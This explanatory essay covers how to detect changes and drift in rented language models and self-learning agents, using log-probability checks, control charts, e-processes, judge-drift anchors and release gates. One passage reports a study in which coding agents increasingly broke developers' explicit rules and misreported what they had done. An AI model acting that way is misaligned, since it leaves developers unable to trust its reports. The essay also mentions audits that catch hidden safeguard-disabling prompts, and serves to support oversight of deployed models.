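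In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing capability. A model gets its capabilities from an expensive first stage of training that the developer doesn't repeat. Later fine-tuning, which is much cheaper, affects which of those capabilities the model displays. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so this switch looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

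The figures above come from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. They support the reply's account of June, when GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. But the March version got about 70% of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime". The March results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, while the study drew its composites at random, so many were even and easy to recognise.

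The coding results show why a change in behaviour matters even when ability improves. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. The model had improved at programming, but any software built to take plain code would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products built on such models.

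OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate versions, so customers could at least see that they differed. A supplier can also change a model's output by accident while its name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed requests across servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

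Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler fault, could drop the most probable next token from consideration. Engineers had removed an older workaround that hid this fault because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

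### How to detect a changed model from outside

A customer can't inspect a supplier's weights, but some suppliers' interfaces return log-probabilities along with the text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one, and these interfaces report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these log-probabilities to check whether a model has changed. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities.

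The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log-probability in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test mixes the samples from both periods, splits them at random many times, and recalculates S for each split. If fewer than, for example, 5% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

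This method, which uses log-probabilities, could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across 290 altered copies of five small models, it scored 0.915, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A method that repeats 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a third, which compares samples of longer answers, scored only 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

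Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which suppliers offer models) hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the suppliers they asked would say what had changed, though one said it makes changes regularly.

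The method's biggest limitation is access to log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers. The method also has trouble detecting LoRA training, which alters the weights far less than full training does. It can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a tendency to stop sooner, and it can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Interface changes can also block the one-token check, as happened on OpenRouter in September 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests there for fewer than 16 tokens of output.

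A later method by some of the same researchers, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. They look for prompts where two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. To find them, they set the model's randomness to its minimum, send each of many short prompts three times, and keep those that get different replies. Even a small change to the model tends to break such a tie, and the model then gives the same reply every time.

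An unchanged model can also repeat itself by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will match a quarter of the time. The method therefore uses five prompts, and all five would produce three matching replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes. The supplier had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion. The method fails when a supplier hides the model's reasoning, because users then can't see the first token.

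If a model's weights are public, a customer can compare the supplier's version with a genuine copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the supplier 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and have the genuine copy answer each prompt 100 times. They score every answer by how predictable its tokens are to the genuine copy, then rank the supplier's answer to each prompt against the genuine copy's 100. If the models are the same, the supplier's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If too many of the supplier's answers rank near one end or in the middle, the models differ.

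Zhu and colleagues mixed altered answers with genuine ones in every proportion and averaged the test's detection rates. The test detected hidden prompts that disable a model's safeguards 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, and copies compressed to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit copies, which are less compressed, only 5% to 13% of the time, compared with a designed false-alarm rate of 5%. Customers can't use the test on models such as Claude or GPT because they have no genuine copy to run.

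These tests differ in what they count as a change. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to ignore legitimate differences in how suppliers run the same model. It met its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected a supplier that swapped the model in 10% of replies, using a few hundred requests. This is useful for catching a dishonest supplier, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behaviour can vary even when the supplier considers the model unchanged, and that tests for substitution tend to average this variation out. A retailer cares about any change that affects refunds, even if the supplier is honest.

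Even the most sensitive test could miss a fault like the misrouted requests of August 2025. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a check that sends one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging over a day's checks could hide the abnormal result. A positive result also doesn't show that the agent has got worse. The retailer could use these cheap checks to trigger replays of its own tickets, and also replay some on a schedule.

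### Does an agent decay simply by running longer?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, in simulation, systems of several agents begin to drift after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modelled 847 workflows and took the correct answers from the simulation's own settings, so the result depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't measure any working agent. The limitations section mentions data from financial services and 18 months of observation, but the methods describe only simulated workflows.

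The timing of the drift also seems to depend partly on how it was measured. Rath's stability index uses windows of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the simulated workflows had drifted by interaction 52. If each window must be full, these workflows drifted almost as soon as the index could detect it.

A model doesn't get worse with use. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* says, "Without human intervention, these models are static." If the model, prompt, tools and memory are the same, the refund agent starts its ten-thousandth ticket exactly as it started its tenth. But text can build up in a long conversation, in stored notes or in the files the agent edits.

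Long tasks do fail more often, for a simpler reason. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability

r^H

With a per-step success rate of r = 0.99, the agent completes about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A 100-step task would have the same chance of success in June as in March, so the lower success rate on longer tasks isn't drift.

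*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks of different lengths. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to reveal each link. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four steps, but its success rate fell to 87% with eight steps and 13% with 16. On three other kinds of task, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Early mistakes can explain much of that fall, since an agent that gets one account balance wrong will carry the error into later sums.

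The models were mostly small or old, and each success rate on the chain task seems to be based on only 15 attempts. Current agents can do much longer tasks. Baumann and colleagues cite reports that agents complete half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. Mittal also projects 24% success on 100-step production tasks, but the formula gives practically zero at the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step, so the projection isn't a sound basis for planning.

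When Mittal shortened the history the model could see, success fell faster as tasks got longer. The Claude Code bug had a similar effect when it deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. Too much history can also do harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises research in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. Many lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. It seems that an agent needs the record of its current task but does worse with a lot of unrelated text.

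Errors can also build up in the agent's work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examines how a model's early errors in a document compound when people repeatedly hand it the same document. The refund agent could introduce errors into a customer's file this way if it rewrote the summary after every contact. Each new ticket would then start from a slightly less accurate record, even though the agent itself hadn't changed.

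Real deployments offer little support for a general decline in agents' behaviour. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, some from an early release of SWE-chat. They looked for cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The overall rate of such cases fell over time, but a growing share involved the agent breaking the developer's explicit rules or misreporting what it had done. Problems also tended to continue from one session to the next in the same project.

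That continuation could come from stored instructions, from a difficult project or from a demanding developer. Suppliers released better models during the period, which could explain the falling rate, and developers may also have learned to give clearer instructions. The analysis also misses cases where developers fixed the agent's mistakes without saying so. Measuring decay directly would require running one unchanged agent for months and regularly giving it the same tasks.

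A retailer can do a small version of this with its own agent by running an old ticket several times with the agent's current history and memory, and several times in a fresh session with neither, using the same model, prompt and tools. If the agent fails only with the history and memory, the accumulated text is probably the cause. Engineers should look for the harmful part before deleting everything, because the agent may still need the rest.

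## How can drift be told from ordinary variation?

Suppose the refund agent escalates 10% of its tickets in a normal week and 12% this week. If it handles 10,000 tickets a week, chance alone rarely moves the rate by more than 0.6 points, so something has probably changed. On a single day with 200 tickets, chance could easily produce a two-point swing. A statistical test can help distinguish a real change from chance, but it can't show whether the change is harmful. The agent may have started escalating too readily, or customers may have brought harder problems.

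*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* treats monitoring as statistical process control, a method developed in factories. The company chooses a score, records how it normally varies, and raises an alarm when a statistic calculated from recent scores crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms, and staff who see too many of them start to ignore real alarms.

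### What to measure

Ordinary software monitoring covers speed and error rates. According to AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, subtle drift tends to appear first in an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it picks and how often it escalates. For the refund agent, the useful signals would be:

| Signal | When it arrives | A harmless reason for a change |
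|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as reversed refunds and repeat complaints | Days to months later | A courier strike causes more disputes |
| Mix of tool calls | At once | One new lookup tool replaces two old ones |
| Escalations to staff | At once | More customers report fraud |
| Refusals | At once | More people write after the return period has ended |
| Cost and number of steps | At once | Customers order more items at a time |
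| Judge scores | Within hours | The judge's supplier has updated its model |
| Fixed test tasks | On a schedule | A new policy has made the expected answer wrong |

Many harmless changes in the agent's results come from changes in what customers ask. Say the agent handles 95% of simple questions well and 70% of disputes. If disputes make up 10% of tickets, its overall success rate is 92.5%. After Christmas they make up 30%, and the rate falls to 87.5%, although the agent handles both types as well as before. The retailer should compare success rates within each type of ticket, or recalculate the overall rate using the old mix of tickets.

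Fixed test tasks avoid this problem because the inputs stay the same. If the agent scores worse on the same 200 stored tickets, then the agent, its tools or the scoring has changed. However, these tasks can't show whether the agent struggles with a new kind of request, and as with any held-out set, the agent must not learn from them.

Outcomes are the most meaningful signal, but they arrive late, which can make recent work look better than it is. If 3% of tickets eventually lead to a complaint but only a third of those complaints arrive within a week, last week's tickets will show a complaint rate of about 1%, compared with 3% for tickets from the spring. The retailer can avoid this error by comparing tickets at the same age, for example by counting only complaints that arrived within seven days of the ticket. It still needs faster signals to notice trouble before the complaints arrive.

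### The population stability index

The mix of tool calls is available immediately, and the population stability index reduces a change in such a mix to one number. If bᵢ is the share of category i in the baseline period and aᵢ is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. Here is the calculation for a refund agent that has started giving more refunds:

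| Tool call | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Refund | 20% | 32% | 0.056 |
| Escalation | 10% | 8% | 0.004 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.076 |

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable, so this change would raise no alarm even though the share of refunds has risen by 60%. If the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week and the average refund is $60, the retailer is paying out an extra $72,000 a week. The index gives refunds and parcel lookups the same weight, so a company should also monitor each expensive or irreversible action separately.

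The 0.1 level also doesn't adjust for the amount of data. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 20% to 32% across 10,000 calls, but with only 50 calls a day, an unchanged agent would exceed 0.1 roughly one day in ten. The index is a convenient dashboard summary, but it is a poor alarm unless the company measures how much it varies in normal weeks.

### Comparing texts

Customers' messages and the agent's replies don't fall into ready-made categories. One way to compare two sets of these texts is to turn each text into an embedding and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

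A classifier can test for drift. The retailer labels last month's messages "old" and this week's "new", then trains a simple model on half of them to predict the label from the embedding. If nothing has changed, the model will label about 50% of the other half correctly. With 400 messages in that half, split equally between old and new, chance would rarely take the score above 55%, so a score of 58% would be strong evidence that the old and new messages differ.

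Such a test can detect changes that nobody thought to count, including harmless ones. After Christmas, for example, the classifier would quickly learn to use the word "gift" to identify new messages. Someone should therefore read the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new. If they are all about unwanted gifts, the next step is to check how well the agent handles such messages.

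### Small declines that add up

Normal daily variation can mask a slow decline. Suppose the judge normally fails 3% of the refund agent's tickets. With about 1,400 tickets a day, the daily failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. A traditional control chart would raise an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or 4.35%, so a rise to 3.7% could last for weeks without triggering it.

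CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds the daily excesses together:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's rate, μ is the normal rate, and k is a small allowance for noise, often half the smallest rise worth catching. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset a later decline. Suppose k is 0.3 points and the alarm level is 2 points. If the judge fails 3.7%, 3.4%, 4.0%, 3.6% and 3.9% of tickets on five successive days, the sum is 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and then 2.1, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day even though every daily rate stayed below 4.35%.

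The Page-Hinkley detector works similarly but compares each value with the running average of all the data so far, so engineers don't need to know the normal rate beforehand. For both detectors, engineers usually choose the alarm level by running the detector on past data from a period when nothing changed. The false-alarm rate they measure applies only to streams of about that length.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

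An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if someone runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. A dashboard reruns the test whenever new data arrive, and each run is another chance for a false alarm. Twenty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Tests on overlapping data aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the monitor runs.

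Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often a rolling test for drift raises false alarms. The test, which Li describes as the standard industry practice, checks the gap between a judge's scores and people's scores and is repeated after each new score. On streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time, and on another dataset 67%.

When the judge did change partway through, the same test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams. It seemed to detect the change in the other 44, and faster than any alternative, but it would have raised an alarm in many of those anyway, since it did so in three quarters of the streams where the judge never changed.

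### Betting that something has changed

An e-process is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. It can be thought of as the wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 and bets, on each ticket, that the agent has got worse. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair and the bettor can't expect to make money, so growing wealth is evidence of a change.

Suppose the judge normally fails 10% of a certain type of ticket. Let rₜ be 0.9 if it fails ticket t and −0.1 if it passes the ticket, so the average is zero at the normal rate. Wealth changes according to

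Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ (1 + λrₜ)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the result. With λ = 2, a fail multiplies the money by 2.8 and a pass multiplies it by 0.8. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Seven invented tickets might go like this:

| Ticket | Judge | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $1.00 |
| 1 | Fail | $2.80 |
| 2 | Pass | $2.24 |
| 3 | Pass | $1.79 |
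| 4 | Fail | $5.02 |
| 5 | Fail | $14.05 |
| 6 | Pass | $11.24 |
| 7 | Fail | $31.47 |

The alarm sounds when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5% that is $20, which the bettor passes on the seventh ticket. A fair game can turn $1 into $20 at most one time in 20. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *E-valuator* that this limit covers the chance of ever reaching $20, so staff can check the total after every ticket. Their method uses the same idea within a single task to stop an agent that will probably fail.

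The size of the bet affects only the speed of detection. If the failure rate doubles to 20%, a bettor with λ = 2 needs roughly 110 tickets to reach $20, while one with λ = 1.1 needs about 70. Nobody knows in advance how large a change will be, so practical methods adjust λ using the results so far.

With λ = 2, a bettor who starts 100 ordinary tickets before the change would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left when it comes, and would have to win back the losses before raising an alarm. Adjusting the bets reduces these losses. Another solution is to give a new bettor $1 at every ticket and add up everyone's money. The threshold then provides a weaker guarantee, because money is added at every ticket. Setting it at 20 guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 tickets. A retailer that wants this wait to be at least 10,000 tickets on average would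 have to set the threshold at 10,000.

### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

All of this assumes that the scores mean the same thing from week to week. The judge is usually a rented model too, and a new version or an edited scoring prompt can make it give lower scores for the same work. The refund agent's scores then fall even though its work is as good as ever, and the retailer may roll it back needlessly.

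Li's system is built to separate the two cases. A cheap judge scores every item, and a strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random 30%. Comparing their scores on the sampled items gives an estimate of the cheap judge's error. For example, if the cheap judge averages 0.80 on refund tickets but scores the sampled ones an average of 0.06 higher than the strong judge does, the corrected average is 0.74.

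A separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion bets that the average has fallen more than 0.05 below normal. They are separate because a decline in one topic can disappear in the overall average. When Li made quality fall slightly in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it. Using separate monitors requires a higher alarm level. With 30 monitors sharing a 10% chance of a false alarm, each one must reach $300 instead of $10.

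To detect changes in the judge, Li adds an anchor set of 200 items that people have already scored. After every fifth item in the stream, the strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The agent can't affect the result because the anchors and their human scores never change. If the usual gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed. One set of bets gains when the judge becomes harsher, and another gains when it becomes more lenient.

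When the quality monitors raise an alarm, the system waits for a set number of further items before attributing the alarm to the agent. If the anchor monitor has already raised an alarm, or raises one during the wait, the system attributes the quality alarm to the judge instead.

Li tested this on people's ratings of AI assistants' answers and of summaries of Reddit posts. Each stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. One change replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Another told the original judge to score more strictly, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23. With a wait of 300 items where it mattered, the results were:

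| What changed | Result counted | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False alarms | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Quality fell | Blamed on the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge became more lenient | Blamed on the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge became stricter, with or without a fall in quality | Blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The 60 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. The quality monitors respond only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them, so the system had almost no opportunity to blame the wrong thing. The runs with a stricter judge are the real test of attribution. (Li's summary gives 240 out of 240 for the Reddit posts, but the detailed results list 120 runs.)

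In 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on assistant answers, quality had also fallen. The system is designed to attribute such cases only to the judge, because the quality scores aren't reliable until someone has dealt with the judge. A retailer that gets this verdict therefore can't assume its agent is fine. When the judge hadn't changed, the system also missed 17 of the 60 falls in quality on assistant answers, and it attributed two to the judge.

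The anchor monitor has to be fast enough to detect a change in the judge before the system attributes it to the product. In runs with an artificial shift of 0.25, only 50 anchors, one anchor after every 20 items, and a wait of 50 items, the system attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when they came entirely from the judge. A longer wait helps. On assistant answers with the stricter judge, extending the wait from 50 items to 300 cut the wrong verdicts from 29 of 120 to 10. At the retailer's 10,000 tickets a week, waiting for 300 takes about five hours.

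Li also tested a Page-Hinkley detector on the same anchor scores, after setting its alarm level on 60 unchanged streams. Its false alarm rate was 8% on assistant answers and 3% on summaries, but it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process. (The 97% probably leaves out two of the 60 alarms because they came before the change.) The e-process needed the human scores but no unchanged streams for calibration. It took a median of about 500 items to detect the lenient judge, which is eight hours for the retailer but over a month for a company with 100 tickets a week.

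Scoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, or around 70% with the 300-item wait. A version that cost 21% as much missed most falls in quality. At Li's prices, the strong judge could score 10,000 short answers for $15.60, so the retailer would save only about $5 a week. The saving grows with the length of the text, and an agent's trajectory can be far longer than the 600 tokens Li assumes. Li's figures also leave out payments to the people who score the anchors.

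The experiments used public datasets of single answers with artificial streams, so they don't show how well the method works on multi-step agents in production. The anchors can also go out of date. If the retailer cuts the return period from 60 days to 30, the scores from a judge that applies the new policy will differ from the old human scores, and the monitor will wrongly report judge drift. People then have to score the affected anchors again. Because the anchor monitor pools all topics, it may also be slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as fraud.

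### Behavioural fingerprints

An agent can change a great deal while its success rate stays the same. It might start checking each order three times, which costs more and keeps customers waiting but still ends in the correct refund. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to catch such changes by reducing each trajectory to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was, whether it recovered from errors, and how much the run cost.

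Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. If d is the difference between the averages, S describes how the numbers normally vary together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, then

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) dᵀS⁻¹d

Suppose the fingerprint contains only the number of tool calls, and each version does 20 runs. The old version averages 4 calls and the new one 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Then T² = (400 / 40) × 1² = 10, and chance alone would produce a value that large about three times in 1,000. When the fingerprint contains more numbers, the test also accounts for those that normally rise and fall together, such as steps and cost.

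Bhardwaj tested this with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The fingerprint test reported a change in 86% of comparisons, using about 20 runs each, while a test of pass rates with 100 runs never did, because every pass rate stayed at 100%. Bhardwaj didn't introduce any faults on purpose, so we can't tell how many of the reported changes were false alarms. The runs were also short, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens depending on the model.

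AgentAssay tests agents before release, and Bhardwaj leaves continuous monitoring to future work. Extracting the fingerprint from production logs would take little computation because it doesn't require a judge. A retailer could use the fingerprint to decide which trajectories people should read, but a changed fingerprint alone is weak evidence that the agent has become worse.

### Betting on text

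Most monitors look for a change that somebody chose in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor work out what has changed as it goes. It combines the classifier test with the betting game:

1. The system turns past texts into embeddings, or into answers to yes/no questions that a language model proposes.
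2. It estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate texts from before and after that point.
3. It bets that the next text will look more like the later ones than a typical text from a stored calibration set does.
4. It updates its wealth and repeats the process, with a new $1 entering the game each time.

The system has to choose its classifier before the next text arrives, and it can't train on the calibration set. Otherwise it could win bets by fitting noise. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

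In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Of the practical monitors, the version with yes/no questions detected the change fastest, and it learned to check whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor that the researchers had set to track ambiance from the start was slow because their example texts didn't match how reviewers write about it.

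Another test used notes from doctors' appointments at the University of California, San Francisco, which an AI system drafts and clinicians correct. The researchers built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known update to the model. All the adaptive monitors again beat the fixed ones, but this time embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change by showing that clinicians less often had to reorganise a draft or cut unnecessary material. Many of the clinicians agreed that the notes had improved.

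So the monitor had correctly detected an improvement. A retailer that used it on the refund agent's replies would also get alarms after successful updates, and someone would have to read the explanations to tell good changes from bad. The model that answers the yes/no questions must also stay the same, or the monitor will have its own judge drift.

### Which past should the agent be compared with?

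A self-learning agent is supposed to change, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from each other while the correct answers to some questions changed. A control chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms as the agents adapted. A chart that compared each step with the previous 200 steps rarely did.

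However, Helm and colleagues proved that the rolling baseline has a serious limit. If a score shifts once and stays at its new level, a rolling window of w steps can detect the shift only during the next w steps. After that, the window contains only shifted data, and the new level looks normal. (The proof assumes that scores don't depend on each other, which isn't true of real agents.) CUSUM doesn't remove the time limit if its normal rate comes from the same window. It retains the evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but adds none afterward.

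A slow decline may never trigger an alarm that compares each week with the average of the previous four. Suppose the refund agent's success rate starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point every week. The four-week average is only 1.25 points above the current rate, so an alarm set for a two-point drop doesn't go off. After 20 weeks the success rate is 80%. With a baseline fixed at 90%, the same alarm would have gone off in the fifth week.

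AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then updating it weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. This prevents too many alarms about intended changes, but it also means that the baselines for the fastest-changing agents are replaced most often. If the retailer uses only a rolling baseline, it will probably notice a broken tool but could miss months of gradual decline.

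The better choice depends on the signal. Some signals should never get worse, such as success on fixed test tasks or the share of refunds that follow the policy. For these, the retailer can freeze the baseline and raise an alarm only when the figure falls. It should change the baseline only for a stated reason, such as a new returns policy. If the judge changes, the retailer can have the new judge rescore the stored trajectories from the baseline period, so that the same judge scores both periods.

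Learning is meant to change other signals, such as the mix of tool calls and the length of replies. For these, the retailer can start a new baseline with each approved version and keep the old ones to compare today's agent with last year's. This is harder when versions change very quickly. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, the refund agent would handle only about 300 tickets per version. With a normal failure rate of 3%, chance alone could move the rate by two percentage points in either direction, so the retailer would have to combine data from several versions to detect a smaller change.

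A frozen copy of an older agent can help explain a decline. The retailer could give the copy a random sample of live tickets in a shadow run and have the same judge score the first action each agent proposes. If both agents' scores fall, the likely cause is something they share, such as the customers, the tools or the judge. If only the current agent's scores fall, the main suspect is what it has learned since the copy was made. The copy needs the old model as well as the old prompt and memory, so if the model is rented, the comparison is possible only until the supplier withdraws that version.

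## What must an update prove before it goes live, and how is it undone?

Monitoring catches a bad update only after customers have encountered it. A company can stop many bad updates by testing every update before release. Some harmful updates will still pass, so the company also needs a way to undo them.

### From candidate to incumbent

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a complete release sequence called Evidence-Governed Evolution. Suppose the refund agent proposes to keep its lesson about adding up the prices of damaged items. The sequence would go like this:

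1. Freeze the candidate. Engineers record its exact model, prompt, memory and tools, and nothing may change until they decide.
2. Test it on fresh cases that nobody used to build or tune it.
3. Require a gain on a goal stated beforehand. For example, the share of refunds with the right amount must be at least three points higher than the incumbent's.
4. Require non-inferiority on every protected ability. For example, the candidate may be at most two points worse than a fixed reference version at checking identities.
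5. Check fixed rules, such as which tools the agent may call. A high score can't make up for a broken rule.
6. Run a canary release with a small, limited share of the real work.
7. Commit the candidate as the new incumbent if the canary meets criteria set in advance.

A candidate update can fail because the tests show harm or because they provide too little evidence either way. The current version stays live in both cases, but the log should record the reason, since a candidate that failed for lack of evidence might pass a larger test.

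Lonkar tested the statistical part of this sequence only in a simulation with invented scores, not on a working agent. Most parts of the sequence are long established in software releases and statistics, but nobody has yet shown that the whole sequence is practical for agents.

### How many cases a test needs

The candidate and its comparator handle the same tickets, and each ticket gives one number, the candidate's score minus the comparator's. If scores run from 0 to 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1. Let d̄ be the average difference over n independent tickets. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − a, the true average is no lower than d̄ − h, where

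h = √(2 ln(1/a) / n)

For a 5% error rate, ln(1/a) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The half-width h then determines how many tickets the test needs, and how long a retailer with 10,000 tickets a week must wait for them:

| Half-width | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 10 hours |
| 5 points | 2,400 | Under 2 days |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 10 or 11 days |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 6 weeks |

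With a five-point margin and 2,400 cases, the candidate passes only if its average score on those cases is at least as high as the reference's. A candidate exactly as good as the reference would pass only about half the time. To make a pass likely, Lonkar's method counts the half-width twice, which quadruples the number of cases. The retailer would then need about 9,600 cases for a five-point margin and 60,000 for a two-point one.

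Each protected ability also needs its own cases. If one ticket in 2,000 concerns a product recall, the retailer gets five such tickets a week and would need nine years to collect 2,400. For rare but important tickets, the retailer has to write or simulate cases, or accept a much wider margin.

Faster release cycles make the problem worse because fewer fresh tickets arrive between releases. A daily cycle brings about 1,400, which gives a half-width of 6.5 points, while a five-hour cycle brings about 300, which gives 14 points. On this evidence, a retailer that released daily couldn't rule out a loss of several points each day.

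Fortunately, Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, in which the two versions get opposite results on almost every ticket. Most updates change far less. Suppose the versions get different results on 4% of tickets, half of them in each direction. Tests that take this into account need far fewer cases for a two-point half-width:

| Test | Cases needed | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 15,000 | Independent tickets and a limited range of scores |
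| Empirical Bernstein | 2,100 | The same, plus the measured spread of the differences |
| Ordinary paired test | 270 | An approximation that needs a reasonable number of disagreements |

The ordinary test is the least trustworthy here, because 270 tickets would contain only about 11 disagreements. With 620 tickets, an equally good candidate would pass about four times in five. The retailer collects that many in less than half a day, so daily releases with a two-point margin are feasible for common kinds of ticket if each update changes little. A five-hour cycle is still too short unless the retailer has much more traffic.

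All three tests assume independent tickets. A thousand complaints about one late delivery provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones, so the retailer should sample by customer or incident.

### Counting what an update breaks

Many self-learning systems keep a change if it raises the average test score. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that changes kept under this rule broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already do, across five benchmarks and four models.

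The proposed alternative, SAGE, counts only tasks on which the two versions' results differ. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each of these tasks is at most 50%. Five wins and three losses raise the average, but a candidate with even odds would do at least that well 36% of the time. It would win all eight only 0.4% of the time. SAGE accepts the change only if a result that good would be unlikely by luck. It can also weight losses more heavily than wins and cap the share of solved tasks that a change may break.

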